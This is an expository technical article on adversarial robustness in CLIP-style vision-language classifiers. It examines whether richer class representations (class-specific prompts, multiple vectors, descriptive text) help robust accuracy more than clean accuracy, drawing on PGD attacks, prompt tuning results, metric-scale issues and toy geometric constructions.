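# Does adversarial robustness require richer class representations than clean accuracy does?

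## How a vision-language model classifies images, is attacked, and is tuned with a few examples

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give the right answer when someone has altered its input to cause a mistake. With images, the alteration (the "perturbation") is usually a change in pixel values too small for a person to notice. A neural network that labels nearly all ordinary photographs correctly can mislabel nearly all of them after they are altered this way. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to explain this and to build more robust networks.

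To decide that a photograph shows a beagle, a classifier compares the photograph with a representation of each class on its list. A class representation may be one list of numbers or several, and its designer can let it express more or less about the class. Researchers have not settled whether a classifier needs richer class representations to resist adversarial perturbations than to label unperturbed images. The most direct evidence comes from models in which researchers can change the class representations without changing the rest of the network.

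### CLIP's classification rule

The best known of these models is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with a text. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length, called features. Training adjusted both encoders so that the features of an image and its text pointed in similar directions, and the features of mismatched images and texts pointed in different ones.

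CLIP has no built-in list of classes. The user supplies one in words, by writing a prompt $t_k$ for each class $k$, such as "a photo of a beagle". The text encoder $g$ turns the prompt into a text feature $w_k = g(t_k)$, and the image encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into an image feature $f(x)$. The score of class $k$ is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$s_k(x) = \cos(f(x), w_k) = \frac{f(x)\cdot w_k}{\|f(x)\|\,\|w_k\|}$$

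A softmax then converts the $K$ scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability (the "argmax"):

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(s_k(x)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j(x)/\tau)}, \qquad \hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k \; p_k(x)$$

Dividing the cosines by the constant $\tau$, called the temperature, magnifies small differences between them. Suppose two classes have cosines of 0.28 and 0.25. At $\tau = 0.01$, the smallest value that CLIP's training allowed, the gap of 0.03 becomes 3, and the first class gets about 95% of the probability. The temperature never changes which class gets the highest probability, but it does change how steeply the probabilities respond to a small change in the image, which matters for attacks.

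Radford and colleagues point out that once the list of classes is fixed, CLIP is a linear classifier whose weights the text encoder produces. CLIP chooses between two classes based only on which side of a flat boundary the image feature lies, and the two text features alone determine that boundary. The text feature is therefore CLIP's representation of a class, and it consists of 512 numbers in the version that most of the experiments below use.

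The wording of the prompt affects the text feature and therefore the accuracy. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by writing "A photo of a" before the class name. Averaging the text features from 80 prompt templates added another 3.5 points.

### Adversarial examples and how attacks find them

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition of an adversarial example. For an image $x$ that the classifier correctly labels as class $y$, it is another valid image $z$ that lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and that the classifier labels as something other than $y$. Distance is usually measured with the l-infinity norm, $\|z-x\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, so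 any number of pixel values may change.

Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A limit of $\varepsilon = 1/255$ therefore lets an attacker change every red, green and blue value by one brightness level, and $\varepsilon = 4/255$ allows four levels, or about 1.6% of the full range. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Because the attacker can move each one up or down separately, these small changes can add up to a large change in the image feature.

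The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the loss $L = -\log p_y(x)$, which is large when the classifier gives the true class a low probability, and it repeatedly changes the image so as to raise that loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)$$

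Suppose $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the step size $\alpha$ is 1/255, and earlier steps have moved one red value from 120 in the original image to 122. The attacker runs the current image through the image encoder, computes the cosines with all $K$ text features, and obtains the loss. The attacker then works backwards through the network to find the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The step uses only the sign of the slope, so the red value rises to 123 if its slope is positive and falls to 121 if it is negative. If the red value has left the range from 116 to 124, the projection $\Pi$ returns it to the nearer end, and it also keeps every value between 0 and 255. The attacker updates all 150,528 values this way at once, and the next step starts from the new image.

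With CLIP the slope depends on the text features, so an attacker has to choose a prompt too. In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) tried the same six prompts for attacking and for classifying. The attack did the most damage when the two prompts were identical, except in one case, where the difference was 0.06 points. The classifying prompt also affected accuracy. Under the most damaging attack on each, accuracy was 10.55% with "this is a photo of a" and 8.53% with a string of random letters.

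Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and a stated limit on the perturbation. The definition includes the attack because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein found that PGD can fail because its step size is fixed and because the slope of its loss can shrink to zero when a classifier is very confident. They addressed this with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and one doesn't use slopes. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack nearly always gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. An adaptive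 attack, designed with full knowledge of a particular defence, may lower robust accuracy further.

### Training against attacks

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Mądry and colleagues express it as a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

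The inner maximum is the attack, which seeks the perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss most for the current parameters $\theta$. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, training alternates between the two, running a few PGD steps on each batch of images and then updating the parameters once. This multiplies the computation required, since each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

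CLIP did not receive such training, so it is vulnerable to attack. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a large standard CLIP model that labels 76.6% of ImageNet's test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0% under attack at 4/255.

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed a defence called TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder to pull the feature of each attacked image towards the text feature of its correct class, while leaving the text features unchanged. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original recipe used a two-step PGD attack at 1/255. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a large CLIP model trained with TeCoA at the stronger setting of 4/255 had a clean accuracy of 74.9% on ImageNet and a robust accuracy of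 42.5%.

### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning leaves both encoders frozen and changes only the text input, whereas TeCoA changes the image encoder. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced prompt tuning for CLIP because finding good prompts by hand is slow and small changes in wording can affect accuracy. On one dataset, adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5%.

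The text encoder never sees letters. It receives a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and in CLIP each of these has 512 numbers. Zhou and colleagues replaced the vectors for "a photo of a" with $M$ vectors that training can set freely:

$$t_k = (v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_M, c_k)$$

Here $c_k$ denotes the ordinary word vectors of the class name. The frozen text encoder turns the sequence into a text feature, and classification proceeds as before. Training computes how the loss changes with each number in $v_1, \ldots, v_M$ and adjusts only those numbers. The learned vectors need not correspond to real words.

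With a unified context, all classes share the same $M$ vectors, while with a class-specific context, each class has its own. For 100 classes and $M = 16$, a unified context has 16 × 512 = 8,192 learned numbers, and a class-specific context has 100 times as many, 819,200. Both produce one text feature of 512 numbers per class, or 51,200 numbers for the whole classifier. The extra parameters let training move each class's text feature separately. With a unified context, moving the feature for "beagle" also moves the features of the other 99 classes.

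In adversarial prompt tuning, Li and colleagues kept the min-max objective of adversarial training but minimized over the prompt vectors alone. Each training step attacks a batch of images using the current prompts, then updates the vectors on the attacked images. Given enough training images, this method achieved higher clean and robust accuracy on average than hand-written prompts.

### The usual test bed

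Li and colleagues reused 11 datasets that Zhou and colleagues had used to study clean accuracy. The table lists the datasets' class counts, the hand-written baseline prompts, and the number of learned values in a class-specific context with $M = 16$.

| Dataset | Subject | Classes | Hand-written prompt | Class-specific values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | general objects | 1,000 | a photo of a … | 8,192,000 |
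| SUN397 | scenes | 397 | a photo of a … | 3,252,224 |
| StanfordCars | car models | 196 | a photo of a … | 1,605,632 |
| Flowers102 | flowers | 102 | a photo of a …, a type of flower | 835,584 |
| Food101 | dishes | 101 | a photo of a …, a type of food | 827,392 |
| UCF101 | human actions | 101 | a photo of a person doing … | 827,392 |
| Caltech101 | general objects | 100 | a photo of a … | 819,200 |
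| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 100 | a photo of a …, a type of aircraft | 819,200 |
| DTD | textures | 47 | … texture | 385,024 |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 37 | a photo of a …, a type of pet | 303,104 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 10 | a centered satellite photo of a … | 81,920 |

Training uses 1, 4 or 16 labelled images per class, called "shots", or the full training set. EuroSAT has ten classes, so 16-shot training on it uses 160 images. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues used 100 shots instead of the full training set to save computing time. Testing always uses the full test set, and published averages usually give each dataset equal weight, so EuroSAT counts as much as ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

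The image encoder is normally a ViT-B/32, a mid-sized network that cuts the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, with weights from TeCoA training. The attack limit $\varepsilon$ is either 1/255 or 4/255. Prompt tuning uses a PGD attack with three steps of size $2\varepsilon/3$. Testing uses a PGD attack with 100 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$, which starts from a random point and uses the same prompts as the classifier. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same number of datasets, the same two limits and the same two attacks.

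Before any tuning, hand-written prompts give an average clean accuracy of 45.2% and a robust accuracy of 32.1% in the 1/255 experiments, compared with 33.0% and 10.3% in the 4/255 experiments. Clean accuracy does not depend on the attack, so the difference in clean accuracy implies that the two sets of experiments use different encoder weights. Any comparison between them therefore reflects a change of encoder as well as a change of attack.

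### Why the image encoder must already be robust

Li and colleagues also tried adversarial prompt tuning on a standard CLIP image encoder, one without robust training. It did no better than hand-written prompts, and in some runs the training collapsed. They attribute this to the small number of tunable parameters. That may be part of the reason, but another of their results suggests that the image features are also a cause. They had no success on a standard encoder with a method that discards the text encoder and trains a new linear layer, even though that layer can place each class vector anywhere. If a tiny perturbation can move an image feature far into the region of another class, moving the boundaries between classes will not correct the error.

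Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, seem to contradict this, since they report that tuning prompts on a standard encoder improves robustness. But their attacker doesn't know about the prompt tuning, and so builds perturbations without using the classifier's text features. Li and colleagues run a harder test by giving the attacker the tuned prompts.

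Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust CLIP* that TeCoA trains the image encoder against one fixed set of text features, those of the ImageNet classes, which can distort its features for other classes. The encoder is also already fitted to one hand-written prompt per ImageNet class, so tuning the prompt has less room to improve results on that dataset. TeCoA is also no longer the strongest option. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), most newer robust fine-tuning methods beat it on clean accuracy, and Wang and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 60.0% on ImageNet at 4/255 with a larger model that they trained adversarially from the start.

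Freezing the image encoder makes it easier to isolate the effect of class representations. In ordinary adversarial training, the whole network trains at once, so a gain in robustness could come from changes in the image features or the class representations. With a frozen encoder, researchers can train a unified context and a class-specific context on the same images with the same attack procedure, and each clean image has the same feature under both. The perturbations differ because the attacker targets whichever text features are in use, but any difference in clean or robust accuracy must come from the text features that training produced.

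## What "richer" can mean, and what exactly is claimed

Giving each class its own prompt vectors is one way to make class representations richer. There are at least five others, and a result about one may not apply to the rest.

### Six senses of richness

The simplest change is a longer prompt, with more learned vectors ($M$) around the class name. The text encoder turns the whole prompt into one text feature of 512 numbers, whether $M$ is 1 or 64. A longer prompt therefore changes which text features training can reach, and how easily, but doesn't let the classifier store more about a class.

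Class-specific context includes unified context as a special case, because training could give every class the same vectors. The best possible class-specific prompts are therefore at least as good as the best unified ones, but training may not find them. Li and colleagues expected class-specific context to help on complicated tasks and to need more training images, since its extra parameters make overfitting easier.

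A classifier can also store several vectors per class. *Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) argues for this because members of one class can look very different from one another. In the paper's tests, CLIP recognised 97.3% of typical pears but only 45.2% of peeled pears and 30.3% of puréed ones. *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision–Language Model Adaptation* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP's image features for pet photographs form clusters that partly reflect the background. One small cluster contained Saint Bernards, Leonbergers and Newfoundlands near water.

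Counting learned values does not distinguish these senses of "richer". *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares one prompt of 64 vectors with four prompts of 16. With a unified context, both have 64 × 512 = 32,768 learned values, but the long prompt yields one text feature per class and the short prompts yield four.

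One way to make a class representation richer is to use more descriptive text. The usual template only names the platypus, while a descriptive prompt might compare it to a beaver with a duck's bill. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write such descriptions. They keep the five descriptions whose text features are closest to those of the bare class name, then average the image's similarity to these five.

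Experiments like this usually change the number of texts along with their content, which makes it hard to tell what caused a gain. Moayeri and colleagues tested a control that adds random words or characters to the class name and averages the resulting text features. Over nine datasets, CLIP's clean accuracy averaged 60.7% with ordinary prompts, 61.1% with random additions and 61.6% with real descriptions, so random text produced 0.4 of the 0.9 points gained. On datasets that show objects in different states, such as sliced or diced, real descriptions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 63.7%, while random additions left it unchanged.

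A class representation can also change with the image. The classifier might hold four text features for "beagle" and weight them differently for each photograph. Zhao and colleagues do this with a small network that computes the weights from the image feature. A perturbation then alters both the image feature and the class representation.

Finally, the labels can be finer, with "Arctic fox" and "red fox" in place of "fox". *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) varies the number of output classes in training and tests every classifier on the same two-class task. Training with more classes slightly raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

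### Why averaging text vectors leaves the decision rule unchanged

Suppose class $k$ has $J$ text features $u_{k1}, \ldots, u_{kJ}$, each scaled to length one. The classifier scores the class by a weighted average of their cosines with the image feature, using weights $a_{kj}$ that are the same for every image. The cosine of two vectors of length one is their dot product, and dot products add, so

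$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{kj}\cos(f(x),u_{kj}) \;=\; \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}\cdot v_k, \qquad v_k=\sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{kj}\,u_{kj}$$

The $J$ text features reduce to a single vector $v_k$. Class $k$ scores higher than class $l$ when $f(x)\cdot(v_k-v_l)$ is positive, so the boundary between them is still flat.

Only the length of $v_k$ is new. Two text features 60° apart average to a vector of length 0.87, so a class with scattered texts tends to score lower than a class with similar texts. If the classifier averages the text features first and then takes one cosine, as CLIP does with its 80 templates, this difference disappears too, because a cosine doesn't depend on length.

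Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, choose the weights more carefully, by estimating how well each prompt in a large pool suits a dataset, but the result is still one vector per class. Chen and colleagues average scores instead of text features to preserve the clusters within a class. Their method also amounts to one vector per class, because the weight they train for each text stays fixed at test time. Their classifier therefore has flat boundaries, and any improvement must come from how training arrives at the combined vector.

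A better vector can still be worth having. CLIP's gain on ImageNet from averaging 80 templates required no new kind of boundary.

The argument covers averaging text features, but not averaging the probabilities that several classifiers produce, which can bend the boundary because the softmax is not linear. *Meta-Prompting for Automating Zero-shot Visual Recognition with LLMs* (2024) distinguishes the two and averages text features in its main experiments, partly because running a separate classifier for every description takes too much computation with a thousand classes.

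Taking the best match among several vectors also bends the boundary. Moayeri and colleagues illustrate this with foxes and wolves, since an Arctic fox can look more like a typical wolf than like a typical fox. If features had only two dimensions, each would be a direction on a circle. Suppose "red fox" is at 0°, "wolf" at 50° and "Arctic fox" at 80°, and photographs of each animal lie at the same angle as its text. The average of the two fox vectors points to 40°. A photograph of an Arctic fox is 40° from that average but only 30° from "wolf", so CLIP's rule labels it a wolf. The best-match rule classifies all three animals correctly because it compares each photograph with "red fox" and "Arctic fox" separately.

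One vector per class cannot do the same. With two classes, a single vector for each gives a flat boundary through the centre that cuts the circle into halves, and any half that contains both 0° and 80° also contains 50°.

The circle exaggerates the problem. In 512 dimensions, up to 512 image features can be linearly independent, and a flat boundary can split linearly independent features into any two groups. But a test set has thousands of images, and a robust classifier must also correctly label every permitted perturbation of each one. A curved boundary could plausibly matter more for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy, but the geometry alone doesn't show that it does.

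Moayeri and colleagues compromise between averaging and best match by describing each class with hundreds of texts and averaging the image's similarity to the 16 closest. This raised average clean accuracy on the nine datasets to 62.6%, so curved boundaries can be useful even without an attack. When they averaged over fewer texts, accuracy on the hardest classes kept improving, but overall accuracy eventually fell, because a single misleading text from a wrong class can then determine the prediction. An attacker might exploit the same weakness by pushing an image towards the nearest text of a wrong class. *Benchmarking In-the-wild Multimodal Disease Recognition and A Versatile Baseline* (2024) combines a best-match score with an averaged one as a hedge.

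Weights that depend on the image also allow curved boundaries, because $v_k$ then differs from one image to the next. In Zhao and colleagues' method, one setting controls how far the weights can vary. As this setting grows, the weights approach $1/J$ for every image, and the classifier again uses one vector per class. Finer labels can also make the rule richer. A classifier that picks the best of "Arctic fox", "red fox" and "wolf" and then merges both foxes into "fox" is using best match among several vectors.

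### Three claims

People who say that robustness requires richer class representations could mean three different things. To separate them, let $r$ measure richness in one chosen sense. Let $C(r)$ and $R(r)$ be the clean and robust accuracy that a given training procedure reaches at richness $r$, and let $C^*(r)$ and $R^*(r)$ be the highest clean and robust accuracy that any classifier of richness at most $r$ could reach.

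One claim is that richness is necessary for robustness. For a clean target $c$ and a robust target $\rho$, this means that some level $r$ is enough for the first but not for the second, while a higher level $r'$ is enough for the second:

$$C^*(r)\ge c, \qquad R^*(r)<\rho, \qquad R^*(r')\ge\rho \;\text{ for some } r'>r$$

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) makes a claim of this form about classifiers in general. He assumes that robust classifiers exist, since people seem to classify images robustly, and considers three reasons why training fails to find them. Learning one might take more examples or more computation, or a robust classifier might have to be more complex. Only the last is a claim about necessity in the sense above. The other two are about the difficulty of learning, and could hold even if a very simple robust classifier existed.

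Part of the necessity claim is true by definition. Robust accuracy counts only images that the classifier also labels correctly without an attack, so a classifier with 60% robust accuracy has at least 60% clean accuracy. Reaching 60% robust accuracy therefore takes at least as much richness as reaching 60% clean accuracy, but whether it takes more is an open question. A single simple classifier that reached the robust target would refute the claim for that target. Failing to train one would not prove the claim, since a better training method might succeed.

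A weaker claim is that richness helps robustness more than it helps clean accuracy. Going from $r_1$ to a higher $r_2$, robust accuracy rises, and it rises by more:

$$R(r_2)-R(r_1) \;>\; C(r_2)-C(r_1), \qquad R(r_2)>R(r_1)$$

The remaining possibility is that richness helps both clean accuracy and robustness, and the two differences are equal or too close to tell apart. Richer class representations would then make classifiers better, but robustness would not need them more than clean accuracy does. Only the claims that robustness alone requires richness, or that it gains more from richness, describe an asymmetry, and neither claim implies the other. For example, richness might help robustness more when training images are scarce, yet be unnecessary because a simple representation does as well once there are enough images.

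How the classifiers were trained also matters. Li and colleagues measure clean and robust accuracy on the same prompts, which they tuned on attacked images, so their results show how richness affects the clean accuracy of a robustly trained classifier. Measuring how much richness ordinary classification needs would require a second set of prompts, tuned on unperturbed images. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* does train separate classifiers for ordinary and robust classification.

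### The verdict can depend on the scale

There is more than one reasonable way to compare two gains in accuracy, though subtraction seems the natural one. In a hypothetical case, a richer representation raises clean accuracy from 90% to 91% and robust accuracy from 50% to 53%.

| Scale | Clean, 90% to 91% | Robust, 50% to 53% | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1 | 3 | robust |
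| Growth relative to the starting accuracy | 1.1% | 6% | robust |
| Share of errors removed | 10% | 6% | clean |
| Shift in log-odds | 0.12 | 0.12 | neither |

The log-odds of an accuracy $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the logarithm of the number of correct answers per wrong one. They rise from 2.20 to 2.31 for clean accuracy and from 0 to 0.12 for robust accuracy. Depending on the measure, the same four accuracies can therefore show an asymmetry in favour of robustness, one in favour of clean accuracy, or none.

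Statisticians know this problem well. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction "removable" if some change of scale makes it vanish. In one of their examples, a study of lung cancer, smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. The joint figure would be about 221 if the effects multiplied and 30.9 if the excess risks added. The data were compatible with addition but fell far short of multiplication. Addition was the relevant scale because the study was meant to inform policy on helping people exposed to asbestos to stop smoking, for which the number of extra cancers matters. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) offers another criterion for choosing a scale, which is how uniform the effect is across groups, because a more uniform effect is more likely to predict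 the effect in a new group.

The problem is unavoidable with clean and robust accuracy. Whenever both rise, and robust accuracy starts and ends below clean accuracy, stretching the lower part of the scale enough makes the robust gain larger, and stretching the upper part does the same for the clean gain. Many such scales would be absurd, and Berrington de González and Cox warn against removing an interaction by adopting a scale that nobody can interpret. But percentage points, errors removed and log-odds are all easy to interpret, so that warning doesn't rule any of them out.

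Some empirical evidence supports log-odds. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compares many models' accuracies on an original test set and a newly collected one. For ImageNet, a straight line explained 98.4% of the variation in untransformed accuracies and 99.6% in log-odds. The new photographs were not adversarially attacked, so the pattern may not extend to robust accuracy.

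Two kinds of result don't depend on which increasing scale is used to measure accuracy. One is that richness raises one accuracy and lowers the other. The second is that one of two classifiers with the same clean accuracy has higher robust accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) builds on a similar idea, again for natural changes in the images. It fits a trend that predicts a standard model's accuracy on changed images from its accuracy on the original ones, and defines "effective robustness" as accuracy above that trend. For prompt tuning, one could ask whether, at the same clean accuracy, a richer representation gives higher robust accuracy than extra training images do.

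### The retention ratio

Robust accuracy depends partly on how good the classifier was before the attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) gives this as its reason for reporting an attack's success rate instead. As *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) defines it, the success rate counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly at first, and measures the share that the attack turns into errors. The complementary measure is the retention ratio:

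$$\text{retention ratio} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

On a single dataset, this is the share of correctly labelled images that stay correct under attack, or one minus the attack's success rate. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) uses a similar ratio for natural changes in the images. For the hand-written prompts in Li and colleagues' experiments, the published averages give a ratio of 71% at 1/255 (32.1 divided by 45.2) and 31% at 4/255 (10.3 divided by 33.0).

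A higher ratio of robust to clean accuracy does not always mean a better classifier. If clean accuracy falls from 90% to 80% while robust accuracy stays at 50%, the ratio rises from 56% to 63% although neither accuracy has improved. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, keeps clean and robust accuracy separate because one number cannot represent both dimensions of the trade-off.

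Using the retention ratio also means choosing a scale, since the ratio stays constant only when both accuracies grow by the same proportion. Suppose a richer representation adds 0.5 to the log-odds of both accuracies, starting from the results for hand-written prompts at 4/255. Clean accuracy would rise from 33.0% to 44.8% and robust accuracy from 10.3% to 15.9%. The retention ratio would rise from 31% to 36%, even though clean accuracy would gain about twice as many points. An equal increase in log-odds always raises the ratio when robust accuracy is below clean accuracy, so a rising ratio is weak evidence that richness helps robustness in particular.

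Averaging over many datasets adds another problem, because the ratio of robust to clean accuracy depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. When Zhao and colleagues tested the hand-written prompts at 4/255, the ratio was 57% on Caltech101, 26% on ImageNet and 7% on FGVCAircraft. Dividing the average robust accuracy over all 11 datasets by the average clean accuracy gives 31%, whereas averaging the 11 separate ratios gives 26%. The first method gives more weight to datasets with high clean accuracy. Leaving out Caltech101 would reduce its result from 31% to 25%.

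The overall ratio can change even when every dataset's ratio stays the same. On StanfordCars, the hand-written prompts had a clean accuracy of 10.3% and a robust accuracy of 0.9%. If better prompts tripled both, the ratio on StanfordCars would stay at 9%, but the ratio for all 11 datasets would fall from 31.5% to 30.2%, because StanfordCars has a low ratio and would carry more weight.

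## The case that robustness needs a more complex classifier

One can easily invent a task, using only two classes on a circle, in which robustness requires richer class representations than clean accuracy does.

### An example on a circle

Suppose again that features have two dimensions, so each image's feature is a direction on a circle. Class A has two clusters of images, at 0° and 150°, and class B has two, at 200° and 320°. Each cluster holds a quarter of the images. An image's margin is the angle between its feature and the nearest boundary between the classes. An attacker can rotate any feature by up to 18° either way, so an image keeps its correct label under attack only if its margin is more than 18°.

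With one vector per class, the boundary is a straight line through the centre, and each class gets half of the circle. To label every unperturbed image correctly, class A's half must contain 0° and 150° but neither 200° nor 320°. It does so if it starts $t$ degrees before 0°, for any $t$ between 0 and 30. The margins of the four clusters, in degrees, are then

$$m_{0}=t, \qquad m_{150}=30-t, \qquad m_{200}=20+t, \qquad m_{320}=40-t$$

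Class A's two margins add up to 30°, so they cannot both exceed 18°. The attack therefore always succeeds on at least one cluster, which limits robust accuracy to 75%. A boundary that mislabels a cluster without an attack does no better, because it also mislabels that cluster under attack.

A classifier can store two vectors per class, one for each cluster, and give each image the class of the closest vector. The boundaries then lie at 175° and 340°, halfway between neighbouring clusters of different classes, and every margin is at least 20°.

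| Rule | A at 0° | A at 150° | B at 200° | B at 320° | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per class, at 70° and 250° | 20° | 10° | 40° | 20° | 100% | 75% |
| Two vectors per class, best match | 20° | 25° | 25° | 20° | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the two vectors, rescaled to length one | 12.5° | 17.5° | 32.5° | 27.5° | 100% | 50% |
| Average of the two vectors, not rescaled | 11.7° | 18.3° | 31.7° | 28.3° | 100% | 75% |

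Averaging the two vectors of each class removes the advantage. Class A's average points to 75° and class B's to 260°, so the boundaries fall at 167.5° and 347.5°, and both of class A's clusters are within the attacker's reach. CLIP averages over 80 templates this way. If a classifier averages scores instead, the averages keep their lengths of 0.26 and 0.50, and the boundary turns by less than a degree, just enough to put the cluster at 150° out of reach.

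The example meets the earlier definition of necessity because, for a target of 100%, one vector per class is enough for clean accuracy but not for robust accuracy, while two are enough for both. With $t=15$, one vector per class withstands any rotation below 15°. No classifier can withstand more than 20°, because the clusters at 320° and 0° are only 40° apart. A second vector per class is therefore necessary only for attacks between 15° and 20°, and the positions of the clusters were chosen to create that gap. The example proves that robustness can require richer class representations, but it gives no reason to think that beagles and foxhounds are arranged this way.

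### Classes made of many clusters

The gap grows with the number of clusters. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) study two classes with $K$ clusters in total, whose centres are orthogonal unit vectors. They compare two rules. One uses only the average direction of each class's centres. The other adds up the input's similarities to every centre after raising each to a power, so that the closest centre dominates.

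If the clusters are tight, both rules label nearly all unperturbed examples correctly. The averaging rule fails once adversarial perturbations are slightly longer than $1/\sqrt{K}$, while the other rule works until they reach about $\sqrt{2}/2$, or 0.71, which is half the distance between two centres.

With one vector per class, it is impossible to keep every cluster centre more than $1/\sqrt{K}$ from the boundary. Let $w$ be the difference between the two class vectors, scaled so that the lowest score any centre gets in favour of its own class is 1. Then $w$ has a component of at least 1 along each of $K$ perpendicular directions, so by Pythagoras' theorem its length is at least $\sqrt{K}$. A centre's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of $w$, so the lowest-scoring centre lies within $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the boundary. One vector per class can therefore withstand rotations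 of about 18° with ten clusters and 6° with a hundred, whereas a separate vector for each cluster withstands 45° in both cases.

These results apply to class representations more directly than most theory does, because one can read the space as CLIP's feature space and the centres as several text features for one class. But they depend heavily on the assumption of right angles. If the clusters of a class lie close together, their average is close to each of them, so averaging loses little.

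Training may not produce separate vectors even when the classifier has room for them. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that gradient-based training of a two-layer network on data like this leads to accurate but fragile classifiers, even when the network has far more neurons than it needs and a robust solution exists. In a similar setting, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) traced this fragility in *Feature Averaging* to each neuron converging to an average of the cluster centres of one class. An experiment in which richer prompts fail to improve robustness would therefore not refute the necessity claim, since training may not have used the extra room.

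Li, Pan and colleagues also proved that training recovers the separate centres if each example carries the label of its cluster. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by merging the classes into two groups of five. Networks trained on all ten labels distinguished the two groups more robustly than networks trained on only two. This conflicts with *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, where training on more classes lowered robust accuracy. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of class representations, because each network learned its image features from scratch and the finer labels may have improved them. Even in theory, finer labels don't guarantee robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues describe a network that identifies every cluster correctly and is as fragile as the averaging one.

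### Nakkiran's hypotheses and constructions

Most theory about complexity and robustness concerns whole classifiers. Nakkiran discusses three hypotheses, which can all be true, and traces two of them to earlier work. Schmidt and colleagues described a task where robust learning takes more examples, and Bubeck and colleagues described one that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly under standard cryptographic assumptions. Nakkiran's contribution was to support the third hypothesis, that a robust classifier must itself be more complex.

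In his simpler construction, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of $n$ input coordinates independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With $n$ = 100,000, a classifier that adds up the coordinates and reports the sign of the sum is almost always right, since the sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316. But an attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000. Random noise of the same size is harmless because it only raises the standard deviation to about 329.

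Other linear rules fail too. If a rule gives coordinate $i$ weight $w_i$, the attacker can lower the correct label's score by $0.5\sum|w_i|$, while the coordinates' slight agreement with the label raises it by at most $0.02\sum|w_i|$ on average. A rule that uses a single coordinate resists the attack, but it is right only 51% of the time. Adding three coordinates together raises clean accuracy to 51.5% but cuts robust accuracy to 13%.

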